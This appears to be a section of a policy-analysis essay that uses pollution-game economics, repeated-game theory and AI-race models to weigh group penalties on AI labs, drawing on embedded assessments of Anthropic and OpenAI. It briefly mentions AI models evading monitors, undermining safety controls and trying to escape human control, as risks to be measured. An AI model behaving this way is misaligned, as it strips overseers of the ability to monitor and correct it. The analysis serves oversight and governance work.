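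METR's main estimate used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. Bot Mutiny gives the estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

Whether a fine triggered at a speedup of 2 was due would have depended on which of these calculations the regulator used. The company and its assessors also described the same evidence differently. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version it said that exceeding 2 seemed plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks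 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

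Anthropic faced no fine, so it had less reason to dispute the figures than it would have under a safety budget. If a large fixed penalty applied at 2, labs would argue over every choice in the analysis. A proportional penalty would give them less reason to argue, because it would differ only slightly between 1.9 and 2.1.

The error in this example is also partly a matter of definition. Repeated samples from a lake average out to the true concentration, but repeating METR's calculation with the same data wouldn't settle whether it should include the other developers' models.

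### Incident counts and estimated probabilities

Regulators could instead count incidents, such as a model evading its monitors or breaking into another company's systems. Counts are easy to add across labs, but incidents can be counted only after they happen. Regulators would have to hope that small incidents give warning of large ones. They would also have to decide how many small incidents are as bad as a serious one.

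Chance affects a total more when the events are rare. If catches are independent, a fleet that averages 12 loggerhead turtles a year, the number Hawaii's fleet caught in 2005, will reach the limit of 17 by chance in about one year in ten. Chance would affect AI incident totals even more, because one fault in a widely used model can produce many incidents at once.

Counting incidents also penalises labs for monitoring closely, because a lab that monitors all its models will find more incidents than an equally dangerous lab that monitors half of them. Without observers like those on Hawaii's boats, finding incidents often depends on the company's own records. Apollo Research points out that testing the finished model couldn't have caught the 2026 incident involving the software company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

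The estimated probability of catastrophe is also forward-looking, and it can be added up well when the dangers are independent. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) listed among its aims the first comprehensive assessments of near-term risk from loss of control across the whole industry. But Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to set a confident upper bound on the risk even over a few months.

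Suppose the ceiling is a 1 per cent risk per year and an estimate can be too high or too low by a factor of three. To avoid penalising compliant labs, the regulator would have to set the trigger at 3 per cent. Labs that were really running a 3 per cent risk would then escape the penalty about half the time. Experience would not correct the estimates quickly, because a year would pass without a catastrophe 99 times in 100 if the risk were 1 per cent and 97 times in 100 if it were 3 per cent.

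Such estimates rest on judgement, much of it made by people inside the labs. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks from automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. If a fine depended on such a survey, staff would be helping to determine how much their employer paid.

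### Assessors inside the labs

AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine the evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

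Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR was allowed to disclose that information had been redacted. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Even people who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

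Cotra wants assessors to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge the assessors' competence. A group penalty strengthens that argument, since each lab would be penalized based on evidence about its rivals and would want to check it. But Anthropic's reason for the redactions would also matter under a safety budget, because publishing the evidence could help every lab move faster and so increase the total being measured.

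The terms vary between agreements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate review of the same August report, based only on the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

At OpenAI, four organisations have agreed to work as embedded assessors, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a narrower, six-week study of the company's own alignment tests, with these conditions:

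- OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether they get any further access they ask for.
- OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can say publicly if they meaningfully affected its conclusions.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full, unredacted findings.

Transluce itself says that this isn't comparable to employee-level access, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Both NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) judged that the pilot fell short of that promise. The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious problem for a safety budget, because those models may be the most dangerous.

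These agreements produce a separate assessment of each lab, and the assessments don't share a unit. METR estimated a rate of progress at Anthropic, while Transluce will study the quality of OpenAI's tests, so nobody could add the two results together. A lab that admits no assessors goes unmeasured, like the firm whose discharge never reaches the sampling point.

The lake presents the opposite difficulty, because a regulator there can measure the total pollution but not each polluter's share. With AI, assessors can at least examine one lab at a time. If they learned to measure each lab's risk accurately, a government could set a limit for each lab and might not need a group penalty. The best remaining argument for a group penalty would be that one lab's conduct changes the danger from another.

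### When risks don't add up

Suppose two labs could each release a model that gives terrorists the same dangerous help, and either release alone would create a 1 per cent risk. If both release, the total risk is still about 1 per cent, because the second model gives terrorists nothing they couldn't already get from the first.

A proportional penalty on the true total would then fail in a way that it doesn't on the lake, because a lab that expects its rival to release can't reduce the total by holding back, and so releases too. The regulator could instead assess each lab separately, add the two figures, and charge both labs on the sum of 2 per cent. That overstates the danger, but each lab could then lower its penalty by holding back. Segerson notes that a scheme may combine individual actions by a different rule from the one that determines the actual harm.

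The danger may also depend on a single worst lab, such as the one with the most reckless training or the weakest security. Suppose again that only the dirtiest firm's emissions matter on a lake, and that each unit of them costs every firm 5. If all five firms emit the same amount, their payoffs are the same as on the ordinary lake. Each firm gets 12.5 when they all emit 5 units and 4.5 when they all emit 9.

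The incentives are different, however. If the others emit 5, a firm that goes above 5 becomes the dirtiest and bears a cost of 5 for each extra unit, which is at least as much as the unit earns. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium even without a penalty. But so is every common level from 5 to 10, because a firm that cuts back alone gives up profit and leaves the harm unchanged. A group penalty on the highest level, fixed or proportional, doesn't remove these bad equilibria, since no firm can lower the penalty by itself.

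Charging only the dirtiest firm would work better. If all five emit 9 and share the top position, any of them can escape the charge by emitting slightly less, so they undercut one another until they reach 5. To do this with AI labs, a regulator would need assessors in every lab to identify the worst one. One advantage of a group penalty is that it gives the careful labs a reason to help the careless one, because that lab's improvement lowers everybody's bill.

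One lab's safety research can reduce the danger from labs that did none. Suppose one firm on the lake invents a filter and gives away the design, which lowers total pollution by 1 unit. With no penalty, the inventor gains 1 from the cleaner water. If the total is above the ceiling and each firm pays 4 per unit above it, the inventor also saves 4. Its gain of 5 equals the invention's value to the whole group. An ordinary tax on each firm's own emissions would not reward the inventor for reducing its rivals' pollution.

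The reward disappears once the total falls to 25, because there is no longer a bill to reduce. The other firms may also use the room the filter creates to emit more. A safety budget would therefore give labs the strongest incentive to share their findings while their total was over the limit.

Labs already learn from one another's safety work, mainly through publications. Cotra reports that researchers at AI companies read competitors' papers and risk reports for practical methods, but that these documents seldom contain enough detail to be as useful as they could be. A group penalty would give labs a reason to supply that detail. The penalty would have to outweigh their fear of helping a competitor, and some of what they published would make the competitor's models more capable as well as safer.

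## What repeated play adds to the penalty

So far, the deterrent has come from a regulator. But the same five firms share the lake every year, so each can decide whether to limit its pollution based on what the others did the year before. This lets them punish a polluter even without a regulator.

### Restraint without a regulator

Suppose every firm follows the same rule: emit 5 as long as the total has never passed 25, and emit 9 forever once it has. Economists call this a trigger strategy, and *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) is the classic analysis of equilibria of this kind. A firm that breaks the rule earns 20.5 in the first year instead of 12.5, a gain of 8. From then on all five firms emit 9, so it earns 4.5 a year instead of 12.5, a loss of 8 each year.

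Whether the gain is worth the loss depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a firm gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. A loss of 8 in every later year is worth 8δ/(1 − δ) today, so restraint pays if

8 ≤ 8δ/(1 − δ)

This holds when the discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a firm's δ is about 0.91, so an ordinary company would easily meet this condition.

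Each year on its own is still an N-person prisoners' dilemma, so the firms hold back only because they expect to meet again. But it is also an equilibrium for every firm to emit 9 each year regardless of what the others have done, and theory alone doesn't determine which equilibrium the firms will reach. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, complains that the one-shot game can't explain why countries ever cooperate and that the infinitely repeated game leaves their failures to cooperate unexplained.

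### A small penalty on top

Now let the regulator charge each firm a fixed group penalty, F, in every year that the total passes 25. A firm that breaks the rule gains 8 − F in the first year. In each later year it loses 8 + F, because the firms stay above the ceiling and go on paying. Restraint then pays if

δ ≥ (8 − F)/16

With F at 4, the firms need a discount factor of only 0.25. In a single year, a penalty of 4 would not deter a lone defector, who would still come out 4 ahead after paying it. The small penalty is useful in repeated play because defection leads to the bad equilibrium, in which every firm pollutes and pays the penalty.

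Repetition helps even more when a proportional penalty is set too low. At a rate of 2, half the correct rate, the firms would choose 7 units each if they met only once. If they meet every year, a firm that defects gains 2 in the first year and loses 22 every year after, so a discount factor of about 0.08 is enough to deter defection.

A penalty requires an authority that can collect the money and keep it out of the firms' hands, but it works even on a firm that cares only about this year. Firms can sustain a trigger strategy without an authority or money, but only if they care about the future, see no end to their dealings, notice a breach soon and believe that the others will carry out the threat.

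### False alarms

Firms that watch only a total can mistake bad luck for cheating. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members can't see one another's sales. A low market price may mean that a member has sold too much, or only that demand is weak. To deter cheating, the members have to start a price war whenever the price falls far enough, even if nobody has cheated.

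Suppose again that readings from the lake can be off by up to 5 units either way. If the firms retaliate whenever the reading passes 25, false alarms end their cooperation so soon that no discount factor is high enough to sustain it. With the trigger at 30 there are no false alarms, but many breaches go unpunished. The firms then need a discount factor of 0.83, and a penalty brings that down more slowly than before:

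| Fixed penalty | Discount factor needed, perfect readings | Discount factor needed, error of up to 5 units and trigger at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 units and there is no penalty, the best trigger is about 29.5, and the firms need a discount factor of about 0.98. Even then a false alarm would end their cooperation after fifteen years on average.

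Less patient firms could aim for a looser limit on their total. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, found that the best output such a cartel can sustain is generally above the level that would maximise its members' joint profit. Adding firms or randomness never brings output closer to that level.

Axelrod, Hardin and Taylor suggested that people could solve collective action problems by reciprocity, cooperating as long as others do, with less need for a central authority. In the model in *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action* (Bendor and Mookherjee, 1987), this works if all players can monitor perfectly how individual choices affect the group's payoff. When monitoring is uncertain in the model, reciprocity quickly loses value, and rewards and punishments from a central authority become relatively more useful.

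They prefer to combine reciprocity inside small subunits with individual incentives from a central authority. On a large lake, for instance, the firms around each bay could watch one another while the regulator dealt with the worst offenders. A later comment, *The Long-Run Advantages of Centralization for Collective Action*, corrected a mathematical error in the model, which strengthened the case for central monitoring and enforcement.

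### More players

The number of firms on the lake does not change the discount factor that a trigger strategy needs. With six firms, the best common level is 4, and a defector gains 12.5 once and then loses 12.5 a year, so the discount factor must again be at least 0.5. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) gives a similar example, in which everyone learns each period whether anybody defected, and that single signal can support cooperation in a group of any size.

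The result changes if players sometimes slip by accident. In a large group somebody nearly always slips, so one player's conduct rarely decides whether the group passes its limit. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that groups that punish everyone together then need patience that grows exponentially with the number of players. They conclude that large groups need precise monitoring and sanctions aimed at individuals. Their example is Quebec's maple syrup cartel, which has more than 7,000 producers. The cartel monitors each member's sales and can impound an offender's syrup, and fear of a price war doesn't seem to be what restrains its members. The theorem is about large groups, so it doesn't show that five firms or five labs would fail.

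Even a small group can fail because its members doubt one another at the start. A firm that begins with restraint gives up 8 in the first year. It gets 8 a year back only if all four others also begin with restraint. If it thinks each of them will do so with probability p, restraint is the better bet when

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1/p⁴

The firm needs a discount factor of 0.71 at p = 0.8 and 0.94 at p = 0.5. A firm with a single neighbour would need only 0.67 at p = 0.5.

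Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, tested this effect of group size with 142 participants in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. They adjusted the payoffs so that the minimum discount factor was the same for every group size. In one of their three games, the payoffs have exactly the same proportions as in the lake example, and the minimum is 0.5. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after a minute on average.

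Pairs cooperated 57 per cent of the time and groups of nine 13 per cent. Pairs and trios learned to cooperate more as they played further games, but larger groups didn't. Groups of four or more almost never had everyone cooperating at once. In a second version, players could also choose any level between full cooperation and full defection, as the firms on the lake can. Cooperation was much lower than in the first version, even though players could have used the middle levels to build trust gradually. Martínez-Martínez and Normann point to related experiments by Boczoń and colleagues, in which communication helped players overcome their doubts.

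An experiment designed to resemble climate policy had similar results. In *Carbon is forever* (Calzolari, Casari and Ghidoni, 2018), participants played in groups of four, and each chose an emission level from 1 to 18 in every round. The instructions told them that the group would do best if everyone chose 3. Self-interested players who never reacted to one another's choices would settle at 12. After each round the game had a 0.92 probability of continuing, although in theory full cooperation required a probability of only 0.28.

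Average emissions were between 8.5 and 9.4, so players achieved only about a third of the possible restraint. Calzolari and colleagues estimated that between 21 and 36 per cent of participants used something like a trigger strategy. Groups that began with high emissions rarely recovered. Groups at Cornell that couldn't talk but faced the threat of a group tax achieved 75 to 82 per cent of the possible gain, though the two games differ too much for a strict comparison.

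Calzolari and colleagues also varied how long the pollution lasted. When it never dissipated, players began more cautiously, at 6.4 units on average instead of 8.3, but emitted more as the stock built up. By the end, 19 of 60 groups averaged more than 15 units, well above the level at which players gain anything by polluting. If AI risk also accumulates, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, labs might show restraint early on and then give up as these players did.

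### Why the others might forgive

Trigger strategies also depend on the firms carrying out a punishment that hurts them. After a breach, all five would earn 4.5 a year forever, when they could agree to ignore the breach and earn 12.5. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argued that players who can renegotiate after a defection may not carry out such a threat. The threat therefore does not deter a firm that expects to be forgiven.

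Barrett looked for a punishment that players would still carry out if they could renegotiate. In his version, the offender cooperates for one round while everyone else defects, and then all return to cooperation. In the lake example, the offender emits 5 for a year while the other four each emit 9. The four would each earn 8.5 that year, but they would earn 12.5 by forgiving the offender, so they forgive instead of punishing.

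Barrett's general condition for full cooperation among N players is

N ≤ (b + c)/d

Here b is what a defector gains from each player that cooperates, d is the same gain for a cooperator, and c is the cost of cooperating. On the lake, b and d are both 4 and c is 12, so the limit is four firms. Five firms exceed that limit however patient they are.

The condition is easiest to meet when cooperation achieves little. In one of Barrett's examples, 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each country's benefit of 150 barely exceeds its cost of 149. He concludes that self-enforcing treaties work worst where the gains from cooperation are largest.

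A regulator's fixed penalty makes this problem worse. With F at 4, the four firms would each pay the penalty in the year they punished the offender, because their emissions would take the total over 25. They would earn 4.5 by punishing and 12.5 by forgiving. So a small penalty makes a trigger strategy a stronger deterrent if the firms believe it will be carried out, but also gives them more reason to doubt that it will. The regulator's own penalty doesn't have this problem, because collecting it costs the regulator little.

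Barrett's limit applies when everyone else joins in the punishment. Froyn and Hovi (2008) avoid it by having only some of the players punish, as Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011) mention in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*. If three firms emit 9 for a year while the offender and one other stay at 5, the three earn 12.5 each and would gain nothing by forgiving. The offender earns 0.5, but so does the innocent firm that stayed at 5.

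### Making up the shortfall

Heitzig and colleagues proposed a rule that keeps the total fixed and changes only the shares. A player that does less than its share one period must do more in the next, and the others may do correspondingly less. For the lake, the rule reads:

new allowance = 5 − α × (own excess − average excess)

A firm's excess is the amount by which it went over its last allowance, and α sets the severity of the penalty. When players benefit equally, any α above 1/δ deters breaches of any size.

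If α is 1.25 and one firm emits 9 units, its excess is 4 and the average excess is 0.8. The next year its allowance is 1 unit and each of the other four firms may emit 6, which brings the total back to 25. The offender gains 8 in the first year but earns −15.5 instead of 12.5 in the second. The other four earn 17 each, more than the 12.5 they would get by forgiving, so they benefit from enforcing the penalty. Once the offender has complied for a year, all five allowances return to 5.

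If the firms can trade allowances, they can avoid the waste of an uneven division. The offender buys a unit from each neighbour at a price of 5, everyone emits 5, and the offender has paid 20 for its gain of 8. Heitzig and colleagues assume either such a market or some other arrangement under which a little more effort costs every player the same. They prove that, under their assumptions, no player or group of players can gain by breaking the rule, and the players will never all agree to replace it.

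Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, by comparison, a country that missed its target had to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the following period, but the other countries' targets stayed the same. Total effort would then exceed the best level, which would give every country a reason to renegotiate. A country could also keep missing its targets without facing any other penalty.

The players enforce this shared limit themselves, without a regulator or a fine, but everyone must know what each firm emitted, and a sample of the lake can't show that. The proof also lets the required effort grow without bound. If the offender ignored its allowance of 1 and emitted 9 again, the rule would set its next allowance at −3. A firm can't emit a negative amount, so if it also refused to buy allowances, the others could only keep raising their own emissions. Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge that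 if effort is bounded, large breaches may benefit players who aren't patient enough.

### A race with a finish line

All of these strategies depend on a next round. Suppose the firms know that the lake will close after ten years. In the tenth year nobody can punish a defector later, so all five emit 9. They will do that whatever happens in the ninth year, so they have no reason to hold back in the ninth year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) states that when the number of rounds is finite, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to defect in every round. In its model, however, a group that can expel defectors can sometimes sustain cooperation even then.

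A small penalty also has no benefit if the players know which round is the last. A fixed penalty of 4 can't deter defection in the tenth and final year, so it can't deter it in any earlier year either. A penalty above 8 works in every year because its effect doesn't depend on future rounds.

People don't reason backwards from the end of a game as strictly as the theory assumes. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite an experiment by Bigoni and colleagues in which pairs cooperated more when they knew the end date than when the game could stop at any time. Companies with a lot at stake might plan further ahead than student subjects do.

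For AI labs, the last round would be the point at which one of them builds a system that its rivals can never match. Nobody knows when or if that will happen, so the strict argument doesn't apply. But the uncertainty lowers the discount factor, because a lab cares less about next year if the race may be over by then. At 10 per cent interest, firms with the lake's payoffs could sustain restraint as long as the chance of the race ending within the year was no more than 45 per cent. A penalty of 4 would raise that limit to about 72 per cent. If the labs expect the chance to rise past the limit by a certain date and stay there, cooperation can't last past that date, and they can reason backwards from it as they would from a known last round. The threat of losing future cooperation also won't restrain a lab that secretly believes it is close to winning.

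A lead that lasts weakens retaliation in another way. Suppose a firm that defects keeps an advantage worth a in every later year, even while the others punish it. The requirement becomes

δ ≥ (8 − F)/(16 − a)

Without a penalty, an advantage of 4 a year raises the required discount factor from 0.5 to 0.67. An advantage of 8 raises it to 1, so no firm is patient enough. If the regulator also charged a fixed penalty of 4 every year, the required discount factor would fall back to 0.5. When a lead lasts, the penalty therefore has to deter violations that retaliation can't.

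The breach might also cause a catastrophe that leaves nobody to retaliate. The prospect of losing its own future earnings gives a firm some reason not to breach, but the firm doesn't count the harm to people outside the industry. Even if a breach were certain to destroy all five firms a year later, a firm would still commit it at any discount factor below 0.39.

Retaliation would itself be dangerous. On the lake, firms punish pollution by polluting, which also dirties their own water. If labs answered a rival's reckless training run with reckless runs of their own, they would multiply the risk the agreement was meant to limit. They would have an even stronger reason to forgive than Barrett's countries, and the rival would know it. Under the rule Heitzig and colleagues propose, total risk would at least return to the ceiling in the next period if the offender complied.

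### Short rounds and watchful rivals

There is a good case that repetition would still help the labs. They release new models several times a year, study one another's releases closely, and in most cases are raising money on the expectation of competing for many years. No experiment or theorem covers the labs directly, but the lake's numbers show how much depends on the speed of response.

A defector profits only until the others react. If the firms could detect and answer a breach within three months instead of a year, each round would be a quarter as long, and they could sustain restraint even if the race had a 93 per cent chance of ending within the year. When they respond once a year, the limit is 45 per cent. Quick detection would therefore solve much of the problem that the race will end, unless it ended within three months.

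METR's staff took eleven weeks to assess Anthropic, which is also roughly three months. But their estimate had a wide margin of error, and for the lake such errors push the required discount factor close to 1. Public releases are easier to see, but they come late. A lab could break an agreement by using a more capable model internally for months, and its rivals would learn of it only after the model had helped to build the next one.

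The labs have one advantage over the firms on the lake, because assessors can examine each lab individually. The other labs could then punish only the offender, as the maple syrup producers do, instead of all abandoning restraint. For example, a lab that used more than its share of a safety budget this quarter could receive a smaller share in the next, with the difference going to its rivals. The threat would be credible because the rivals would gain from carrying it out. It would not deter a lab that no longer expected to need its rivals' cooperation, and for that case the agreement would need a penalty large enough to deter a breach even if the lab placed no value on future cooperation.

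## How the race for a prize changes the result

A firm on the lake that breaks the ceiling alone gains only 8, the difference in value between producing at full capacity and producing 5 units. A lab that breaks a safety budget might win a market. If customers and investors favor whichever lab is ahead, even a short lead could be worth far more than the cost of the skipped safety work. A penalty that deters the firm may therefore be much too small to deter the lab.

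### A prize for getting ahead

Suppose a firm on the lake wins a prize, W, such as one very large customer that high output might attract, if it emits more than every other firm, and nobody wins if there is a tie for first. A lone defector now gains 8 + W, so a fixed group penalty must be at least 8 + W to deter it. If W is 100, the penalty must be at least 108, while a firm that complies earns only 12.5 a year. If the prize is always awarded and tied firms draw lots for it, each firm already expects a fifth of W when all comply, so a penalty of 88 is enough.

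A proportional penalty works less well against this kind of prize. At a rate of 4, a firm that goes from 5 units to 5.1 pays 0.4 and wins 100. Raising the rate doesn't help, because the firm can still win with a smaller increase.

A penalty that rises smoothly can work if the prize does too. Suppose a firm takes w in business from its rivals for each unit it produces above their average. Without a penalty, each firm then emits 9 + w. At w = 4, all five emit 13, none gains any business, and each ends up with −19.5. Each keeps operating because if it shut down, it would still lose 52 from its neighbours' pollution, as well as its customers. To bring the firms back to 5 units each, the regulator has to raise the penalty rate from 4 to 4 + w.

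Formal models of AI development as a race for a prize go back to *Racing to the precipice*, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. In this model, as Polborn explains in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), only one team succeeds, and the risk of catastrophe depends on how careful that team was. *Racing to the precipice* mainly examines how the teams' choices change with what they know about their own strength and their position in the race. Its teams choose only once, so no team can slow down in response to another.

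### Danger as a penalty that nobody has to impose

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms respond to each other continuously. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, and its capability, A, is the sum of its past progress. The safety threshold rises at a steady speed, g, which lies between 0 and 1, and a disaster while the leader is above it ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit at each moment is

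exp(αA − βB)

where B is the rival's capability and α is larger than β. A unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by a proportion of roughly α, and a unit of its rival's lowers it by roughly β. Both firms earn more if they advance together, but each does best by advancing alone.

The hazard works like a group penalty for exceeding a ceiling. It falls on both firms, whoever caused it, and nobody has to collect it or resist requests for a refund. But it depends on the leader's level, not the firms' combined level, and nobody has set its size to match the harm. Each firm weighs only the loss of its own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society.

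In the simplest case the hazard is a constant, λ, everywhere above the threshold. Let both firms start exactly on the threshold with a profit of 1 a year, and let r be the rate at which they discount the future. If both pace, they advance at speed g without risk, and their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β). To each firm that is worth

1/(r − g(α − β))

If both race, profits grow at the faster rate of α − β, but the firms may not survive to collect them. The value to each is

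1/(r + λ − (α − β))

Joint pacing therefore pays both firms at least as much as joint racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together, and the discount rate drops out.

Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.1, g is 0.5 and r is 0.15, with time in years. The condition then requires a hazard of at least 5 per cent a year. At a hazard of 8 per cent, joint pacing is worth 10 to each firm and joint racing is worth 7.7. Ten years of racing at that rate would carry a 55 per cent chance of disaster.

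This comparison isn't enough to make pacing an equilibrium. If each firm had to choose once and for all, its payoffs would be:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces | 10 | 4.3 |
| Firm races | 12.5 | 7.7 |

This is a prisoners' dilemma, like the one on the lake. Pacing can last only because each firm sees the other's progress and can respond. A firm that starts racing gets 7.7 instead of 12.5 if its rival immediately does the same, so it is better off pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when capabilities are visible, pacing can be an equilibrium whenever the condition above holds.

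They find three ranges of hazard:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 5 per cent here, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't. A firm that races forever is sure of more than pacing would give it, however its rival responds.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, which is 10 per cent here, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 10 per cent, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the rival isn't. A leader that slows to the threshold for a year gives up about 10 per cent in profit growth but escapes a larger hazard, so it gains by slowing for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

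If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same boundaries apply to an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value. Faster progress on safety lowers both boundaries, because pacing then means giving up less growth. If the threshold rose at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the boundaries would fall to 2 and 4 per cent.

The firms' starting point matters too. With a hazard of 8 per cent, two evenly matched firms already above the threshold will pause if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because they would lose growth during the pause and the danger continues while they wait. So firms that would have kept to a safety limit from the start may refuse to return to it once they have exceeded it.

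Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies that depend on the whole history of the race. When the hazard is low and the firms discount the future enough, they race forever in every equilibrium that starts on the threshold. When the threshold rises at more than half of full speed and r is larger than α, Fudenberg and Koh can put an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. The limit exists because a firm can always pause, and its rival then has a selfish reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin both. This guarantees each firm a minimum payoff, which rules out any equilibrium so dangerous that the firms would earn less.

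The firms don't always prefer the safest arrangement. Under some conditions, they can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. A limit that served the public would then have to be stricter than the one the firms would agree on.

### Progress that rivals can't see

Fudenberg and Koh represent the internal use of unreleased models with a fixed lag, after which a firm's new capability becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A defector can then build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards. With the numbers used above, joint pacing is always worth 10 to each firm, and the other values depend on the hazard as follows:

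| Hazard per year | Both race | One races and the rival never responds | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 11.1 | 25.0 | none |
| 5.5% | 9.5 | 18.2 | 1.0 year |
| 6% | 9.1 | 16.7 | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 7.7 | 12.5 | 8.2 years |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10.0 | any |

Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is only just large enough to justify restraint. In this example, a lag of several months would hardly matter at a hazard of 8 per cent. But with any lag, both firms racing is also a Nash equilibrium, however high the hazard. When two equally advanced firms race, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because the other then sets the frontier. The five firms on the lake were in the same position when each emitted 9 and owed a fixed penalty.

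If firms can't restart after they stop, delays in learning that a rival has stopped can lead to disaster. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at full speed until each decides to stop for good. When the risk is high, each wants to stop only if the other does. If they see each other stop immediately, neither goes beyond the point where the growth in profit from advancing while the other stands still equals the hazard. But if each learns of the other's stop only after a long delay, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

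The result also depends on trust. *Racing to Ruin* defines trust as a firm's belief that its rival is rational and not one that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, while with moderate trust the firms may stop at once or race forever. Faster detection can make matters worse at first, because a firm may prefer to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes attractive again.

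A pause can also become harder to keep over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that stop advancing AI while their stock of chips keeps growing. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret. After two years it would need less than six, so the other country would have less time to respond. To deter a secret advance, the countries have to monitor each other, and the agreement lasts until the cost of doing so exceeds what one of them gains from it. In Gan's example, it holds for 18.9 months, or 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much.

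### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Labs might race because they ignore the harm they do to one another, as the firms on the lake do, or because they want to win. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan tries to separate the two motives. The model covers a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable, and keeps that share fixed throughout the period. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

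Slowing down has two opposite effects on risk in this model. Safety research has more time to produce results before each new level of capability, but the labs also spend more months exposed to the danger at each level. With Gan's numbers the safety research matters more, so delay reduces the total risk. These are the main results for three labs:

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
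|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race for the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

All four cases assume that labs spend 5 per cent of their computing power on safety research. If they had to spend 25 per cent, the probability would be 53.6 per cent in a race and 4.1 per cent under a common rule. The racing labs would respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, which would cancel part of the benefit.

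Gan explains the difference in speed by how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, the delay must lower cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points to make up for receiving the profits later. When three labs choose separately, each requires 0.75 points because it counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The prize adds another 7.5 points, so the requirement in the full race is about 8.3 points, or 33 times the level under a common rule.

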